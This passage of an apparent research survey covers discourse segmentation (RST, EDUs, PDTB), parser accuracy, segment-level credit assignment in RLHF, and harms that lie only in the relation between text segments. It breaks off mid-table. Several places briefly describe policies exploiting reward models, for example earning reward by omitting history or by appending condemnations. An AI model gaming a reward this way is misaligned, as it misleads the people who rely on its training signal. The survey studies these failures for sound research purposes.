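To build an RST tree, annotators must also choose groupings, nuclei and relations. *How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?* (Morey, Muller and Asher, 2017) measured how well people agree on these choices, using 53 RST-DT articles that each have two separate analyses.

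| What has to match | Laxer scoring (F1) | Stricter scoring (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Span (which units belong together) | 88.3 | 78.7 |
| Span and nuclearity | 77.3 | 66.8 |
| Span and relation | 65.4 | 57.1 |
| Span, nuclearity and relation | 64.7 | 55.0 |

The two columns describe the same analyses. A binary tree over $n$ units has $n-1$ joins. The stricter method scores only those joins, while the laxer one also counts each elementary discourse unit as a span. When two people start from the same division of the text, those extra spans match automatically. Adding roughly one automatic match for every join would raise a score of 78.7 to about 89, which is close to the 88.3 in the table. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend the stricter method, and show that many reported improvements in parsers came from differences in scoring.

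The scores decrease down each column partly because the requirements build on each other. Two annotators can't agree on a span's relation if only one of them marked that span. When both marked the same span, they chose the same relation about 73% of the time (57.1 / 78.7). Disagreements about the tree's shape and about labels both lower the score for complete matches.

The pattern is similar in SciDTB, which has simpler structures and shorter texts. Each unit attaches directly to one other unit, its head. Pairs of annotators who worked separately chose the same head for 75% to 81% of units, but the same head and relation for only 55% to 64%. Where the heads matched, kappa for the relation was 0.70 to 0.77. These annotators had all passed a test on 20 abstracts, so inexperience is probably not the main reason they disagreed.

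Agreement was even lower on relations that don't fit in a tree. In eRST, an extension of RST, annotators can add a secondary relation when a word such as "then" signals a link that the main tree leaves out. Zeldes and colleagues found poor agreement on these relations, revised their guidelines and tested again on different documents.

| What has to match | Before revision, 24 documents | After revision, 12 documents |
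|---|---|---|
| The two points that the relation connects | 0.311 | 0.529 |
| The points and the direction | 0.279 | 0.490 |
| The points and the relation | 0.223 | 0.412 |

Many early disagreements were about whether "And" or "So" at the start of a spoken sentence signals a relation, and about how much text a relation covers. Clearer rules probably helped with both, although the second set of documents may also have been easier.

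Secondary relations make up only 3.4% of the relations in GUM, the corpus of varied English texts that Zeldes and colleagues annotated. But they include more than 14% of its Result relations and more than 10% of its Concession relations. Claims like the one about Mara's tablets state results, and a reward model that used only the main tree would miss about one in seven such statements.

### Parsers as of October 2026

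Current parsers divide text into units about as well as people do, but they are far less accurate at building trees. In *Worth Their Weights?*, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) compared a range of parsers that had to both find the units and build the tree, in English and four other languages. The table gives the best result in each column, and these results sometimes came from different parsers.

| Test texts | Boundaries (F1) | Full tree (F1) |
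|---|---|---|
| English, *Wall Street Journal* (RST-DT) | 98.2 | 55.1 |
| English, 16 spoken and written genres (GUM) | 95.9 | 46.5 |
| Persian, journalism | 94.2 | 34.9 |
| Chinese, five genres | 91.4 | 31.8 |
| Basque, medical, scientific and other texts | 92.7 | 27.4 |
| German, newspaper commentaries | 95.9 | 18.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The parsers assigned one of 18 broad relations on RST-DT but one of 32 finer ones on GUM, and the corpora in other languages are much smaller (the Chinese parser was trained on only 40 documents). Gessler and Zeldes trained each system once, and repeated runs of the German parser varied by up to 3.5 points.

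A full-tree score of 55.1 means that about 55% of the joins were correct, not 55% of the whole trees. A join is correct if the parser and the human annotator group the same stretch of text under one node, give it the same nuclearity and label it with the same relation. In a response with 30 units and 29 joins, a parser at this level would match the annotator on about 16 joins.

Such a score can hide a wrongly attached clause, as in the advice to Mara: "You can keep taking the tablets, because the rash isn't an allergy, as your blood test showed." Suppose the annotator first joins the last two clauses, so that the test supports the claim about the allergy, and then joins that pair to the advice. The parser instead joins the first two clauses and then adds the test. Both trees have an outer join that covers all three clauses, and the parser's counts as correct if its nuclearity and relation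 match the annotator's. The parser then scores 50%, with only its inner join marked wrong, although it has attached the blood test to the advice as a whole instead of to the claim the test was meant to support.

On RST-DT, the parser's score of 55.1 nearly matches the human figure of 55.0. The parser also comes within about two points of human agreement on spans and within one point on nuclearity and relations. The comparison is only approximate, because most of the articles in the human test came from the part of the corpus that parsers train on, and the parsers had hundreds of examples of how this team builds trees. Gessler and Zeldes also did not check whether their models had seen the test trees during earlier training. Even so, parsers are probably near the limit of what this corpus can measure, and a higher score might mean only that the parser had learned one team's habits more exactly.

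Parsers do worst on the groupings that hold a long text together. The next table shows how often two parsers, given the correct units, found the annotators' groupings in RST-DT. They did not have to name the relations. One parser, DMRST, uses an encoder, a type of language model that processes the whole text at once. The other is a larger model that writes out the tree step by step.

| Units in the group | DMRST, 1 billion parameters (% found) | Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters (% found) |
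|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| 3–4 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| 5–8 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| 9–16 | 58.7 | 53.8 |
| 17–32 | 54.5 | 44.8 |
| 33 or more | 33.0 | 25.2 |

A parser is thus fairly good at detecting that two neighbouring clauses belong together, but much less reliable at linking a conclusion to evidence several paragraphs away. Any reward that uses a parser's trees, such as the one in *Align to Structure*, inherits these errors.

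General-purpose models given only instructions and five worked examples did far worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 66.3 for boundaries and 28.2 for full trees on RST-DT, partly because it failed to produce a valid tree for 9 of the 38 articles and each failure scored zero. A version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, whose output was restricted to valid trees, did better on boundaries (89.4) but worse on full trees (24.0). An encoder with 150 million parameters, trained for the task, scored 96.0 for boundaries and 48.6 for full trees. Gessler and Zeldes used models with public weights to let others repeat the tests, so these results don't cover the strongest proprietary models.

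### Why boundaries are easier

People and parsers both identify boundaries far more reliably than relations. Parsers' boundary scores are high partly because about 40% of the boundaries in the RST-DT test articles follow the end of a sentence, where almost any method would succeed. The clause-based approach depends on the boundaries inside sentences. Even where no punctuation marked these boundaries, the best parser found 97.9% of them in RST-DT and 93.1% in GUM.

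Better boundaries wouldn't solve the problem with relations either. When Gessler and Zeldes gave the Qwen 3.6 parser the correct units for RST-DT, its full-tree score rose only from 54.9 to 57.3.

Unit boundaries mostly follow grammar, and a segmenter can often find one from a verb, a comma or a conjunction. Relations often have no explicit marker. Liu, Aoyama and Zeldes (2023), in *What's Hard in English RST Parsing?*, found that a discourse marker such as "but" or "because" signalled only 17% of the relations in the RST-DT test articles and 22% of those they examined in GUM. They trained two kinds of parser five times each and looked for what the repeated errors had in common. Missing markers made errors more likely, but the best predictors of error were whether a relation crossed a sentence boundary and which relation it was.

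Version A of Mara's story, with its "so", is therefore much easier to parse than version B. Liu and colleagues cite results from a 2023 competition in which systems chose the right relation in 79% of cases with a connective and 51% of cases without one, averaged over six collections of text in four languages. Parsers are thus less reliable when the misleading link is unstated.

Labelling how two units relate is hard even when the system is told which units are related. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives two related units, the surrounding text and the direction of the relation, and only has to choose among 17 labels. Its average accuracy over 38 collections in 16 languages was 71.3%.

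Some apparent parsing errors are reasonable alternative readings. Liu and colleagues looked at units containing a marker that didn't match the relation in the reference tree, such as a "then" in a unit that the annotator had linked by contrast. These markers made parsing errors more likely, but they often signalled a real relation that another annotator might have put in the tree. A parser's output may therefore be defensible more often than its score suggests, though the reward would still depend on which reading the parser produced, as with version B.

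### Reliable units can still be the wrong units

High agreement shows that people can apply a manual consistently. Two annotators told to start a new unit after every fifth word would have a kappa of 1, but their units would be useless for judging claims. The kappas of around 0.9 for EDUs are better evidence of useful units, because the EDU manual follows clauses, which often contain statements. But they don't show that EDUs are the best units for scoring a response.

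RST's rules sometimes produce units that can't be judged on their own. *A Dependency Perspective on RST Discourse Parsing and Evaluation* (Morey, Muller and Asher, 2018) discusses a newspaper sentence in which a company announces that it will delay an expansion costing 830 million Canadian dollars, with the amount in US dollars added in brackets. RST-DT doesn't allow one unit to sit inside another, so the brackets split the announcement into "it will delay a proposed two-step, 830 million dollar" and "expansion of its system". A label called Same-Unit records that the pieces belong together. A reward model that scored every EDU separately would have to score these fragments unless it first used the label to rejoin them.

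The same sentence ends by explaining that Canada's crude oil output is shrinking. It is unclear whether the company gave this reason or the journalist added it. RST makes it hard to represent the difference, because a relation's arguments must be continuous stretches of text and the theory doesn't settle which parts of a stretch the relation covers. If an AI assistant made up the reason and attributed it to the company, a fact-checker would need to know who was supposed to have said it.

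Lists cause a different problem because most parsers build only binary trees. Researchers therefore convert a list of three items into a pair joined to a third item, and the pair is a group that no annotator created. Morey, Muller and Asher point out that the conversion can change the meaning of the tree and that it also affects scores, especially when the list is near the top of the tree. Assistants often answer in lists, so a reward with a term for each join would score many groupings that exist only because of the conversion.

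Annotators using a different framework would divide the same text differently. Because the RST-DT and the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) cover many of the same newspaper articles, Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman (2017) could align them in *How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?*. RST trees cover the whole text, but PDTB annotators select only as much of it as a relation needs. They also separately record who said something, whereas RST-DT treats the attribution as a unit with its own relation.

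Consider the sentence "Mara's doctor said the rash was fading before she stopped the tablets."

| Scheme | Units or arguments | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | [Mara's doctor said] [the rash was fading] [before she stopped the tablets.] | Attribution, and a relation of time |
| PDTB | "the rash was fading" and "she stopped the tablets" | A relation of time, signalled by "before" |

If Mara's doctor never said this, the false part of the sentence is the attribution. A reward model that scored only PDTB arguments would miss the error. One that scored RST units would also score "Mara's doctor said", but that unit means little until the model connects it to what the doctor supposedly said.

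RST and PDTB also differ on how units relate. Demberg and colleagues found reasonable agreement between the two frameworks when a connective signalled the relation but low agreement when none did. Each team had trained annotators and a detailed manual, so much of the disagreement comes from the frameworks themselves. For example, PDTB annotators consider which connective fits, while RST annotators consider the writer's purpose, and these can lead to different labels. In the PDTB version compared, annotators also labelled unsignalled relations only between neighbouring sentences in the same paragraph, or between clauses separated by a colon or semicolon.

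Even corpora that follow RST have different rules for dividing text into units. Ju and colleagues note that German RST annotators do not split off relative clauses, while English annotators do. If a policy is trained on German and English responses, those responses could therefore be divided by two different definitions of a unit, depending on which corpus the segmenter was trained on.

### Text that resembles an assistant's answer

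RST-DT contains only newspaper articles. GUM covers more genres, including interviews, textbooks, how-to guides, Reddit discussions, speeches and conversations. The how-to guides and some of the discussions are probably closest to what people ask of an AI assistant, but none of the genres consists of an assistant's answers, with their headings, nested lists, code and citations.

The best segmenter in Ferracane and colleagues' test scored 97.3 on news but 91.7 on the medical reports. It mostly failed by missing boundaries, especially around citations in square brackets and mathematical notation, which the news articles lacked. It scored lowest, 86.6, on the reports' introductions because most of the citations were there, although the annotators agreed almost perfectly on those sections (kappa 0.96). That segmenter dates from 2018, and newer ones may do better. But it failed on formatting that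 people handled easily, and assistants' answers contain plenty of formatting that newspapers don't.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, applied discourse segmenters to the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 produced while answering multiple-choice questions. They used another model to extract the arguments for and against each answer, then replaced each extracted argument with the closest unit found by an RST segmenter or a program that detects PDTB connectives. One annotator marked the relevant passages in 30 pieces of reasoning, 10 from each of three sets of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replacements raised the average similarity to the annotator's passages from 0.68 to 0.81 on one set, 0.79 to 0.88 on another and 0.82 to 0.87 on the third.

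The segmenters were therefore of some use on a model's writing. But the extracted arguments often paraphrased the reasoning or added to it, while the replacements, like the annotator's passages, were exact pieces of the original. Replacing each argument with the closest whole sentence might have helped as much, and Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their check also measured how closely the final passages matched the annotator's, so a segmenter could have misplaced many boundaries without lowering the score.

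## Do linguistic boundaries train better models than arbitrary ones?

Trained people and parsers find EDU boundaries reliably, so developers could use these boundaries in training. But a model might learn just as well from text cut after every fifth token.

When training on segments beats training on tokens, there are three possible explanations. First, grouping tokens leaves the algorithm with fewer decisions to credit. This could help wherever the boundaries fall, so it wouldn't be a reason to prefer clauses. Second, well-placed boundaries can keep a good step and a bad step in separate segments. Third, judges may label a clause more accurately than a fragment, which improves the reward.

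### Treating groups of tokens as single actions

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, ran the closest test. They changed PPO so that several consecutive tokens count as one action. The policy still writes token by token, and an ordinary reward model still gives the whole response one score. But PPO averages the value model's predictions over each group and gives every token in the group the same advantage. They compared four rules for forming groups:

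- Fixed length: every group has the same number of tokens, usually five.
- Random length: groups have 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens in shuffled order, which averages five.
- Parsed phrases: a parser builds a grammatical tree, and a program moves down it until each phrase has at most five tokens.
- Perplexity: a group grows while each new token makes the text less surprising, on average, to the reference model. A token that makes it more surprising starts a new group.

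With fixed groups of five, version A of Mara's story becomes [Mara stopped taking the tablets] [on Wednesday, so her] [rash was gone by Friday] [.]. The parsing rule would produce phrases such as "her rash" and "was gone by Friday".

The table gives results for models with 2 billion parameters. The reward score comes from the reward model on new prompts, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to one from token-level PPO. For code, the fixed groups had 10 tokens and the parser was for programming languages.

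| Grouping | Summaries: reward score | Summaries: win rate (%) | Dialogue: reward score | Dialogue: win rate (%) | Code: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens (PPO) | 0.83 | – | 1.31 | – | 4.92 |
| Fixed length | 1.40 | 78 | 1.55 | 58 | 5.45 |
| Parsed phrases | 1.37 | 78 | 1.64 | 62 | 5.56 |
| Perplexity | 1.27 | 72 | – | – | 5.26 |

On summaries, every way of grouping tokens beat single tokens. Groups of random length (not in the table) and fixed length both scored above parsed phrases, and GPT-4 rated the summaries from random-length groups best for relevance, coherence and consistency. If grammatical boundaries were the main source of the gain, random groups should have lost most of it.

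Parsed phrases did better on dialogue and code, and Chai and colleagues conclude that linguistic information helps, but the margins are small. GPT-4 judged 50 examples per comparison, so the difference between 62% and 58% is two answers. On code, the gap is five or six problems out of 5,000.

They also varied the length of the fixed groups. Treating the whole response as one action gave the highest reward score on summaries, while groups of ten did best on dialogue. A whole response has no internal boundaries, so good boundary placement can't explain its result on summaries. But GPT-4's ratings favoured groups of five, which gave the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency. The reward model may have scored the whole-response version too highly. In one printed example, that version summarises a post about an overweight cat in a single rambling sentence that repeats most of the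 post. GPT-4 isn't a reliable guide to the best length either, since it agreed with human judges on only 58% of summaries from the 2-billion-parameter models.

### Why arbitrary groups can help

The settings used for PPO suggest a reason. In its full form, a token's advantage also includes the one-step advantages of later tokens, written $\delta$ here:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

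The factor $\lambda$ shrinks a later advantage once for each action it is carried back. Chai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and $\gamma$ to 1, and the preferred summaries in their data average 35 tokens. If each token is an action, the final reward reaches the first token at $0.95^{34}$, or about 17% of its strength. Grouping the tokens in fives leaves only seven actions, which raises this to $0.95^6$, or about 74%. The calculation is the same whether each group is a phrase or an arbitrary run of tokens such as "on Wednesday, so her".

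This can't be the whole explanation. RLOO, a simpler algorithm that also treats the response as one action but has no value model, scored only 0.81 on summaries, about the same as token-level PPO.

The experiment didn't test EDUs, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from them. Both EDUs in version A have eight tokens, so a five-token limit would split them. The limit also means that parsed groups were probably shorter on average than the fixed ones, giving PPO more decisions. When the parser and the policy divided words into tokens differently, the program reverted to ordinary token-level PPO, so the parsed version may have been trained partly with the method it was meant to improve on.

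More importantly, the experiment changed the unit being updated but not the unit being scored. The reward model never scored individual phrases, so if clauses are better because a model can judge them more accurately, the experiment could not have detected this.

### Boundaries that decide where credit is measured

In that version of PPO, a boundary only determines which tokens share an advantage. Other methods take a new measurement at every boundary, so boundary placement could matter more for them.

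*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of an unfinished solution by having the policy complete it nine times and taking the fraction of completions that are correct. A segment's credit is the change in that fraction from the segment's start to its end. If three of nine completions are correct before a segment and six of nine after it, the segment gets +1/3.

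One study trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on school mathematics and compared segment boundaries placed at equal token intervals, at line breaks, and according to the policy's uncertainty. The uncertainty method ends a segment once it contains five tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. This method reached the highest accuracy, although it used the fewest samples.

One printed solution suggests why. The problem involves 24 maple trees worth $300 each, but the model multiplies $300 by 600. The model's uncertainty was high at the "6", and a segment boundary falls just before that digit. An EDU segmenter would not divide the text there. However, with a 7-billion-parameter model and harder problems, uncertainty boundaries performed only as well as an earlier method that splits text at line breaks, though they needed fewer segments.

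Much of the improvement over GRPO didn't require segments. GRPO solved 45.7% of the school problems, and the full method solved 56.7%. When Guo and colleagues kept GRPO's whole-response credit but updated only the low-probability tokens, accuracy rose to 53.6%, so this change alone produced 72% of the full gain. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) goes further by redistributing a response's advantage over individual tokens according to entropy. It reports better results than three other credit-assignment methods on every benchmark.

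Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to boundaries. *RREDCoT* (2026) points out that a model may be unsure only because several synonyms fit. After "her rash was", the model might split its probability between "gone" and "cleared", but the choice hardly affects the rest of the answer. *RREDCoT* therefore splits text at generic markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring segments where uncertainty is low. How uncertainty is measured also matters. In *GEAR* (2026), averaging entropy over eight tokens instead of using the current token's entropy lowered performance, apparently because it delayed the boundaries.

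Linguistic and uncertainty-based boundaries may also coincide. According to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), a new segment often begins where the model's confidence drops, as Yin and colleagues assumed. If uncertainty-based segments outperform fixed-length ones, part of the gain could therefore come from splitting at clause boundaries.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, come closest to isolating the effect of where boundaries are placed. They trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine or a calculator. Each tool use has two segments, one for writing the query and one for extracting what the model needs from the result. A final segment gives the answer. A value model predicts the chance of success at each boundary, and a segment's credit is the change in that prediction. A good query can therefore get positive credit even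 when a careless extraction after it gets negative credit.

One of their tests replaces the tool boundaries with the same number of line breaks or random cuts, so fewer decisions can't explain any difference in that test. But outside information enters or leaves the model's context at a tool boundary, which doesn't happen at a clause boundary inside an answer. Even a clear win for tool boundaries would therefore be weak evidence about clause boundaries.

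How credit is computed can matter a good deal even when the boundaries stay fixed. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 48.0 when a segment's credit depended only on the change across that segment ($\lambda = 0$), but 40.9 when the credit included everything that happened afterwards ($\lambda = 1$).

### One progress signal, credited by turn or by token

With agents, researchers can also keep the reward signal fixed while changing the unit that receives it. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) trained agents to carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as moving one alarm and turning off two others. After every turn, programs check whether each part of the task is complete, and the method rewards the turn with 0.5 times any increase in the fraction of checks passed. If a task has three checks, a turn that passes one more receives $0.5 \times 1/3$, or about 0.167.

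In the turn-level version, all tokens in a turn get the same credit. In the token-level version, the credit falls steadily through any turn that makes progress, until the last token gets none of that turn's own reward. In the whole-attempt version, the final progress counts towards the score, but every turn gets the same credit. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the spread over three training runs.

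| Model size | Whole attempt | By turn | By token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 63.2 ± 3.7 |
| 9 billion | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 74.6 ± 4.8 |
| 35 billion | 76.4 ± 1.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 78.5 ± 3.6 |

Crediting turns was clearly better than crediting tokens with the smallest model. At 9 billion parameters the gap was smaller than the spread of the token-level runs, and at 35 billion it disappeared. Ma and colleagues point out that the token version adds no information about individual tokens and only dilutes the turn's reward. The result is therefore evidence against assigning credit in finer detail than the checks measured. It is weaker evidence about boundaries, because no version credited segments that started or ended mid-turn.

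### Better labels on similar units

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward model's training labels. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each response and then marked a few phrases as good or poor. The reward model learned to produce both the critique and the marks. In PPO, tokens in a good phrase got +1, tokens in a poor phrase got −1, and the rest got 0.

The table compares several kinds of reward for summarizing Reddit posts. ROUGE-L is on a scale from 0 to 1 here.

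| Source of reward | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.195 |
| Labels on individual tokens | 0.196 |
| Correctness of each sentence or clause | 0.254 |
| One score for the whole response | 0.262 |
| Phrases marked without an explanation first | 0.275 |
| Phrases based on human feedback | 0.286 |
| Phrases marked after an explanation | 0.291 |

Phrases beat individual tokens by a wide margin, but the two versions used different labels. The token labels covered about 70% of the text, mostly verbs and function words, while the phrase labels covered about 30%, in passages that the critique discussed. We therefore can't tell whether phrases did better because they are a better unit or because their labels reflected better judgements about what deserves a reward.

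Of the methods in these studies, the sentence-and-clause version is the closest to EDU rewards, and it did slightly worse than a single score for the whole response. It also did worse on programming, where the units were code blocks and logical statements, solving 60.3% of problems against 62.5%. But GPT-4o labelled each unit of a summary only for factual agreement with a reference, while the whole-response model was trained on broader preferences, so the worse result could be due to the narrow labels as easily as to the choice of unit.

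The clearest evidence that labels matter comes from keeping the format but removing the explanation. The phrase-based method solved 66.1% of programming problems when GPT-4o wrote an explanation before marking phrases, but 59.2% when it marked them directly. Without explanations, detailed rewards did worse than one score per response.

The results also depended on how the method spread the reward within a phrase. Giving most of the reward to nouns and verbs lowered ROUGE-L on the summaries to 0.237, and giving most of it to the first tokens lowered it to 0.253. Both changes eliminated the advantage over whole-response reward, but they also reduced the total reward a phrase could earn.

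### An experiment with segments of matched length

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to compare each linguistic segmentation with a random one. They would divide the same responses into EDUs, sentences, and two sets of random segments, one matching the EDUs in number and typical length and the other matching the sentences in the same way. Single tokens and whole responses would serve as baselines.

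Matching takes some care. If a program only shuffled the lengths of the EDUs in a short response, many boundaries would land within a word of where they started. It should instead draw lengths from all the responses and keep every cut at least two words from a real EDU boundary. The assistant's claim about Mara's blood test could then look like this:

| Segmentation | Segments |
|---|---|
| EDUs | [You can keep taking the tablets,] [because the rash isn't an allergy,] [as your blood test showed.] |
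| Matched random segments | [You can keep taking] [the tablets, because the rash isn't] [an allergy, as your blood test showed.] |

The experiment would have three parts, each changing only one kind of unit.

**Updated unit.** One reward model scores whole responses in every run, and PPO treats the segments as actions. This repeats the design of Chai and colleagues with real EDUs and proper controls. It should include a token-level run with a higher $\lambda$, so that the final reward fades no faster than it does with segments. If that run performs as well as the segment runs, grouping helped by slowing the fading rather than through the groups themselves.

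To compare segmentations, researchers train a segment-level reward model for each, all on the same preferences between whole responses. PPO updates individual tokens in every run. The rewards within a response must add up to the same total under every segmentation, or the policy could earn more reward by writing text that splits into more segments. Each version also needs the same amount of tuning, since the gain from Yin and colleagues' entropy-based segments vanished when they removed the normalization.

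**Annotated unit.** One group of annotators marks errors in the full text without seeing any segments. A program transfers these marks to each segmentation and divides the penalty for each error among the segments that contain part of it. Other annotators, with the same training and time, label the segments directly. The random segments would probably be hard to label. For example, someone who focused on "an allergy, as your blood test showed" could think the assistant said Mara has an allergy.

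The pattern of results would point to one explanation or another:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| EDUs and matched random segments do equally well, and both beat single tokens | Fewer decisions |
| EDUs beat matched random segments when both use the same transferred error marks | Better-placed boundaries |
| EDUs beat random segments only when annotators label the segments directly | Better labels |

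More than one of these could be true. Comparing EDUs directly with sentences would show which is more useful in practice but not why, because they differ in length as well as in where their boundaries fall. Also testing segments cut where the policy is uncertain would show whether clause boundaries add anything to what the policy's uncertainty already provides. Researchers would need to record how often these two kinds of boundary coincide.

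The judges should not include the reward model used in training, since the policy may have learned to exploit it. Each method would need several training runs and far more than 50 comparisons. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 800 comparisons, excluding ties, before allowing for differences between training runs.

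## Harm that lies only in the relation between segments

Relation-only harm occurs when every segment is acceptable by itself and the harm comes from how they connect. For example, both sentences in Version B of Mara's story are true, but together they suggest that the tablets caused her rash. Better boundaries can't help a reward model detect this kind of harm if it scores each segment by itself.

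Whether a harm is relation-only depends on how the text is divided. The false causal claim in version A fits inside one sentence, but it is relation-only for a model that scores clauses separately. Nearly all harm is relation-only when the segments are single tokens. When the whole response is one segment, the only relations outside it are between the response and something it omits.

### Four forms

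Relation-only harm takes several forms. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Text | What a reader takes from it | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cause suggested by order | "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday. Her rash was gone by Friday." | The tablets caused the rash. | The rash had been fading since Monday. |
| Lost condition | "You can drive while taking the tablets. You can have a glass of wine with dinner." | Mara can drive home after the wine. | With these tablets, either is safe, but not both on the same evening. |
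| Pronoun that supplies a target | "Two tenants on the second floor are ill. They should be thrown out today." | Someone should evict two sick people. | "They" refers to the tenants. |
| Half-truth by omission | "Of the people who used the cream, 90% lost their rash within a week." | The cream works. | 90% of people who used no cream also recovered within a week. |

Readers routinely infer cause from the order in which events are mentioned. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers assume that the fight came first, and many assume that it was a reason for the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them, although both halves are true. A fact-checker that translates text into formal logic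 would accept it, because in logic "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true.

Conditional statements can mislead in a similar way. Suppose tariffs on French goods will rise by 10% whatever happens. Then "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%" is true in formal logic. But people tend to read "if" as "only if", so they conclude that a cut in interest rates would prevent the rise.

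In the pronoun example, the second sentence would be sensible advice if the first had been about two packets of expired tablets. A judge who saw only "They should be thrown out today" would have no reason to object.

The cream example has only one sentence, and the fact that would correct it is missing from the text. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as an accurate claim that leaves out "critical hidden evidence", meaning information that would make the claim's implied message much less plausible. In one example, a politician correctly boasts that unemployment is at a 50-year low but doesn't mention that most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers are no longer counted.

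### Segments that look harmful only when alone

Scoring segments in isolation can also flag harmless text as harmful. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence alone looks like a call for violence, but the first shows that it is about computer jobs.

More often, a response quotes a harmful statement in order to reject it. An assistant might tell Mara, "Some websites advise everyone with a rash to stop all medicines. That advice is dangerous." A reward model that scored the first sentence alone might penalize the assistant for the advice it is warning her about. Over many updates, the policy could learn to avoid naming the errors it corrects.

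*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often classifiers mistake a rebuttal for the misinformation or hate speech it rebuts. The study paired false or hateful posts with replies that rebut them, such as "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." GPT-4 labelled 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation and 9% of the replies to hate speech as hate speech. An older classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

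The classifiers misread some replies even though they were given each one in full, with both the quotation and the rebuttal. Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each reply used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it answered this question incorrectly, compared with 4.5% of those for which it answered correctly.

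GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer systems still have this problem. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a text safety classifier, reports false alarms when innocent sentences contain words such as "charge" and "punish", and when the classifier treats mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing it. It also notes that many of its apparent false alarms involve debatable benchmark labels.

### Why adding up separate scores fails

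The advice about driving and wine shows what goes wrong when a reward model adds up separate scores. Let $a$ be 1 if a response contains the sentence about driving and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ do the same for the sentence about wine. Each is safe alone, so the true score is −1 when both are present and 0 otherwise:

$$h(a,b) = -ab$$

An additive score has a fixed charge for each segment, plus perhaps a constant:

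$$\hat h(a,b) = c + w_a\,a + w_b\,b$$

The least-squares fit uses the values of $c$, $w_a$ and $w_b$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors over the four cases. Adding the driving sentence lowers the true score by 0 if the wine sentence is absent and by 1 if it is present, so the best fixed deduction for it is the average, 0.5. The same deduction is best for the wine sentence, and the best constant is 0.25.

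| The response contains | True score | Best additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0 | 0.25 |
| Driving only | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wine only | 0 | −0.25 |
| Both | −1 | −0.75 |

The additive score penalizes two harmless responses and doesn't penalize the dangerous one enough. More data would not fix this, because in any additive score the first and last rows must add up to the same total as the two middle rows. Here both totals are −0.5, but the correct totals are −1 for the first and last rows and 0 for the middle rows. Whatever values developers assign to the segments, at least one of the four scores will be wrong by 0.25 or more.

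The calculation weights the four cases equally, but a particular harmful pair is probably rare in real training data. If each sentence appears independently in one response out of ten, the best penalty for each drops to 0.1 and the dangerous pair scores only −0.19, so an additive model trained on such data would mostly miss the harm.

The same arithmetic applies to version B of Mara's story, with "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday" as $a$ and "Her rash was gone by Friday" as $b$. With the four cases weighted equally, version B scores −0.75. The accurate version C ("Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday, but her rash had been fading since Monday") contains $a$ but not $b$, so it scores −0.25. A response that mentions neither event scores 0.25, so the policy would get more reward for leaving out the history than for telling it correctly.

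In version A, a sentence scorer could give the whole sentence −1, but a clause scorer could not penalize only the error, even if it counted "so" as part of the second clause. "So her rash was gone by Friday" is false after "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday" but correct after "The redness had been fading since Monday". Penalizing the second clause would also penalize the correct explanation, and penalizing "so" would penalize sound reasoning everywhere.

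Additive scores also mishandle quotations. Suppose a piece of bad advice scores −1 alone and 0 when the next sentence condemns it, and the condemnation alone scores 0. The best additive fit adds 0.5 wherever the condemnation appears, so a policy could raise its score by adding "That advice is dangerous" after good advice.

### True events in a false order

MontageLie, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether automatic evaluators can detect errors that lie only in the relation between statements in longer texts. It has 1,303 source texts, with summaries that rearrange true events from the source into a false story. A summary of Mara's case could read, "Mara stopped taking the tablets. Her rash began to fade. By Friday it was gone." All three events happened, but the rash began to fade before she stopped taking the tablets.

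The evaluators score how well a summary agrees with its source. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those scores separate faithful summaries from deceptive ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen deceptive one, with a tie counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, random scores get about 50 and perfect ranking gets 100. AUC doesn't depend on an evaluator's threshold for rejecting summaries, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low value.

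| What the evaluator checks | Average AUC |
|---|---|
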